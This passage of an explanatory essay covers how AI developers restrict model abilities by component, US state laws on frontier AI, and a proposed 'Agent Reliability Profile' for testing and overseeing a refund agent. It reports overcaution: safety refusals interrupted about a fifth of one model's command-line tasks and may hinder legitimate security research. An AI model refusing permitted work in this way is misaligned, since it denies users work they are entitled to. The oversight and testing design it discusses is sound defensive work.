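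This arrangement handles uneven risk better than a single decision to release or withhold the model. A hospital that wants help with billing doesn't need the abilities that worry Anthropic, while a vaccine laboratory may need them. But the arrangement depends on safeguards that block the right requests and on Anthropic's checks on applicants. Someone who broke into an approved laboratory's account would have the less restricted version.

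Anthropic's biology assessment of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, shows how a component threshold affects safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

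Safeguards can also interrupt harmless work. Digital Applied (2026), citing the card for Fable 5, reports that safety refusals interrupted 20.9 percent of the model's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, then took over. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, so not every refusal was a mistake, and Fable's scores on coding tests were only slightly below those of Mythos. But a firm that bought Fable for long technical jobs would sometimes have been using Opus 4.8 instead.

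OpenAI has also restricted access by component. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, it said a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to its report that Astra's stricter safeguards may affect legitimate security research.

### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish frameworks like these, but don't require a separate result for every component. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.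 A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

California's law requires a developer to explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the developer chooses both the thresholds and the tests. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The risk of a fine makes the framework's wording matter more, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague, because a rule that depends on judgement is hard to break.

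These laws cover the companies that build the most advanced models. The refund firm only buys a product that contains such a model, so it has to set its own conditions for use.

### A claim the firm can test

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way to write those conditions down. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and he and two coauthors are affiliated with MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Their September 2026 working draft is for banks and similar institutions, but they say the approach could work elsewhere.

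An Agent Reliability Profile makes one claim about one deployment, which is a particular model in particular software with particular tools and permissions. The claim is that the agent works reliably within a boundary:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here T is the autonomy tier, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C is the set of controls. The full Profile adds evidence, floors, rules about expiry, and the identity of whoever issued it. The refund agent's might look like this, with invented details:

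| Part of the Profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T3: handles whole refunds and asks an employee for help when unsure or when a case is outside its limits |
| Operational design domain | the seven conditions the firm has already set, such as refunds of up to $150 |
| Permitted actions | look up orders, compute amounts, write case notes, email customers, refund the original card |
| Prohibited actions | change a login, add a new card, edit the refund policy, create other agents |
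| Controls | a payment cap in software, a login check, a log that the agent can't edit |
| Evidence | the result of each test, and the source of every entry in the Profile |
| Floors | stops at least 95% of impostors; passes on at least 95% of the cases it should |
| Expiry | after 90 days, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change |

The tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without anyone approving its actions at the time. Hsu and colleagues modelled them partly on SAE's driving levels. An SAE level reflects only the system's design, but a tier also depends on what happens in use.

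Suppose the firm has an employee approve every refund, which would be T2. If she approves each one within two seconds and never rejects any, the agent is operating at T3, regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally planting incorrect proposals, and intercepting them before they do harm, to measure how many the reviewer catches. This would also make it harder for a vendor to count her approvals as oversight.

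The tier can also depend on the staff rota. At T3 a person takes over when the agent asks, while at T4 the system has to reach a tested safe state by itself. If nobody is on duty over Christmas, the firm relies on the agent to hold the payment and leave the case in the queue, so it should test that behaviour even if it classes the agent as T3 for the rest of the year.

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, mainly by how reversible they are. Reading a record has no side effects, closing a case is partly reversible, and moving money is irreversible. By this measure alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The firm could make refunds less risky by holding each one for a day before sending it, though honest customers would wait longer for their money.

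Every entry also has to show its source, which might be a measurement, a check of the running software, a statement in a signed document, or a named employee's statement. The type of source matters when sources conflict. For example, if the firm's policy allows the agent only to read customer records, but the agent's password also lets it change them, the Profile has to show the conflict.

Assurance has three levels. At Level 1, the firm compiles its documents and settings without running anything. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified outsider tests it. A separate kind of Profile, based on a shared test environment, would let firms compare agents, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods need more work.

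### How a floor blocks approval and an update ends it

Under the draft, one failed safety floor blocks a Profile however high the average is. The agent that averaged 88.2 percent would get no Profile because it passed on only 60 percent of the cases it should have passed on. Raising its other four results to 99 percent would lift the average to 91.2 percent, but the agent would still get no Profile.

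A Profile the firm has issued can also become void. Changes that would ordinarily void it include widening the operational design domain, allowing a more consequential kind of action, removing a critical control, and introducing a new model or software that could alter the behaviour the firm tested. The new model may well be better, but the firm has no evidence yet that the claim still holds.

If the firm tested the refund agent only on Fable 5, the tests wouldn't cover conversations handed to Opus 4.8 when Fable's safeguards triggered a refusal. The firm would have to add Opus 4.8, the weaker model, to the Profile and test it too, or have the agent stop when the switch occurs.

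*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) similarly recommends that an upgraded model pass tests of its limits and handovers as well as its accuracy. In the paper's hospital example, an agent that helps arrange discharges may read charts and compare medication lists on its own, may draft instructions for a clinician to approve, and must never sign a discharge order. An upgraded agent that signed orders would fail even if it were more accurate.

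Arora and colleagues would also have the team justify using an agent before the team writes any limits. The team has to name a measurable advantage, such as a 20 percent cut in discharge delays over 90 patients. Arora and colleagues reject an agent for routine code review because the steps are predictable and simpler software would do.

The refund firm might reach the same conclusion. It has excluded new cards, injuries, split payments and gift receipts from the agent's domain, and the more it excludes, the more the remaining requests resemble ones that a web form and a billing program could handle.

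### Cost, stale tests and false alarms

The most obvious objection is that testing takes too much work. The bank BNY has 20,000 employees building agents on one internal platform, and nobody could test each agent thoroughly. Hsu and colleagues propose giving the platform its own Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. Each agent can then rely on the platform's controls. This saves a great deal of work but concentrates the risk, because one breach of the ceiling voids the Profile of every agent on the platform.

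The refund firm has only one agent but still has to repeat its tests. Each of its two 95 percent floors requires at least 59 cases without a failure, or 118 cases for both. Fable went through three versions between June and November 2026, so a firm that adopted each one would have run 354 cases. Most of these could run automatically, but the impostor tests need people who can imitate a thief convincingly.

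Outdated tests are a bigger problem for developers than for deployers. Once every model passes a test of a dangerous ability, developers can't use it to argue that the next model lacks that ability. But the firm can keep using its identity test even if every agent passes, at least until thieves change their methods.

Whoever designs the tests can also choose convenient components. A developer can test coding thoroughly and leave out the choice of research questions, and a firm can draw its operational design domain around the requests its agent already handles well. A Profile must list what it excludes, which makes these choices easier to spot. Independent testing should help too, but it is still uncommon. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety evaluations for 25 of them, and 23 had no third-party testing.

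The last objection, that floors reject good agents, is a serious one. An agent that correctly passes on 99 percent of the cases it should is well above the firm's 95 percent floor, but it has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 test cases without a mistake. If it is equally good at stopping impostors, its chance of passing both tests is only about 31 percent. The firm could instead use 181 cases per floor and allow up to four failures. This would give the same protection against a bad agent, and the good one would pass each test about 96 percent of the time.

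The firm should decide the number of test cases before it sees any results. If it lets the vendor repeat a failed test until the agent passes, an agent that doesn't meet the floor will eventually pass.
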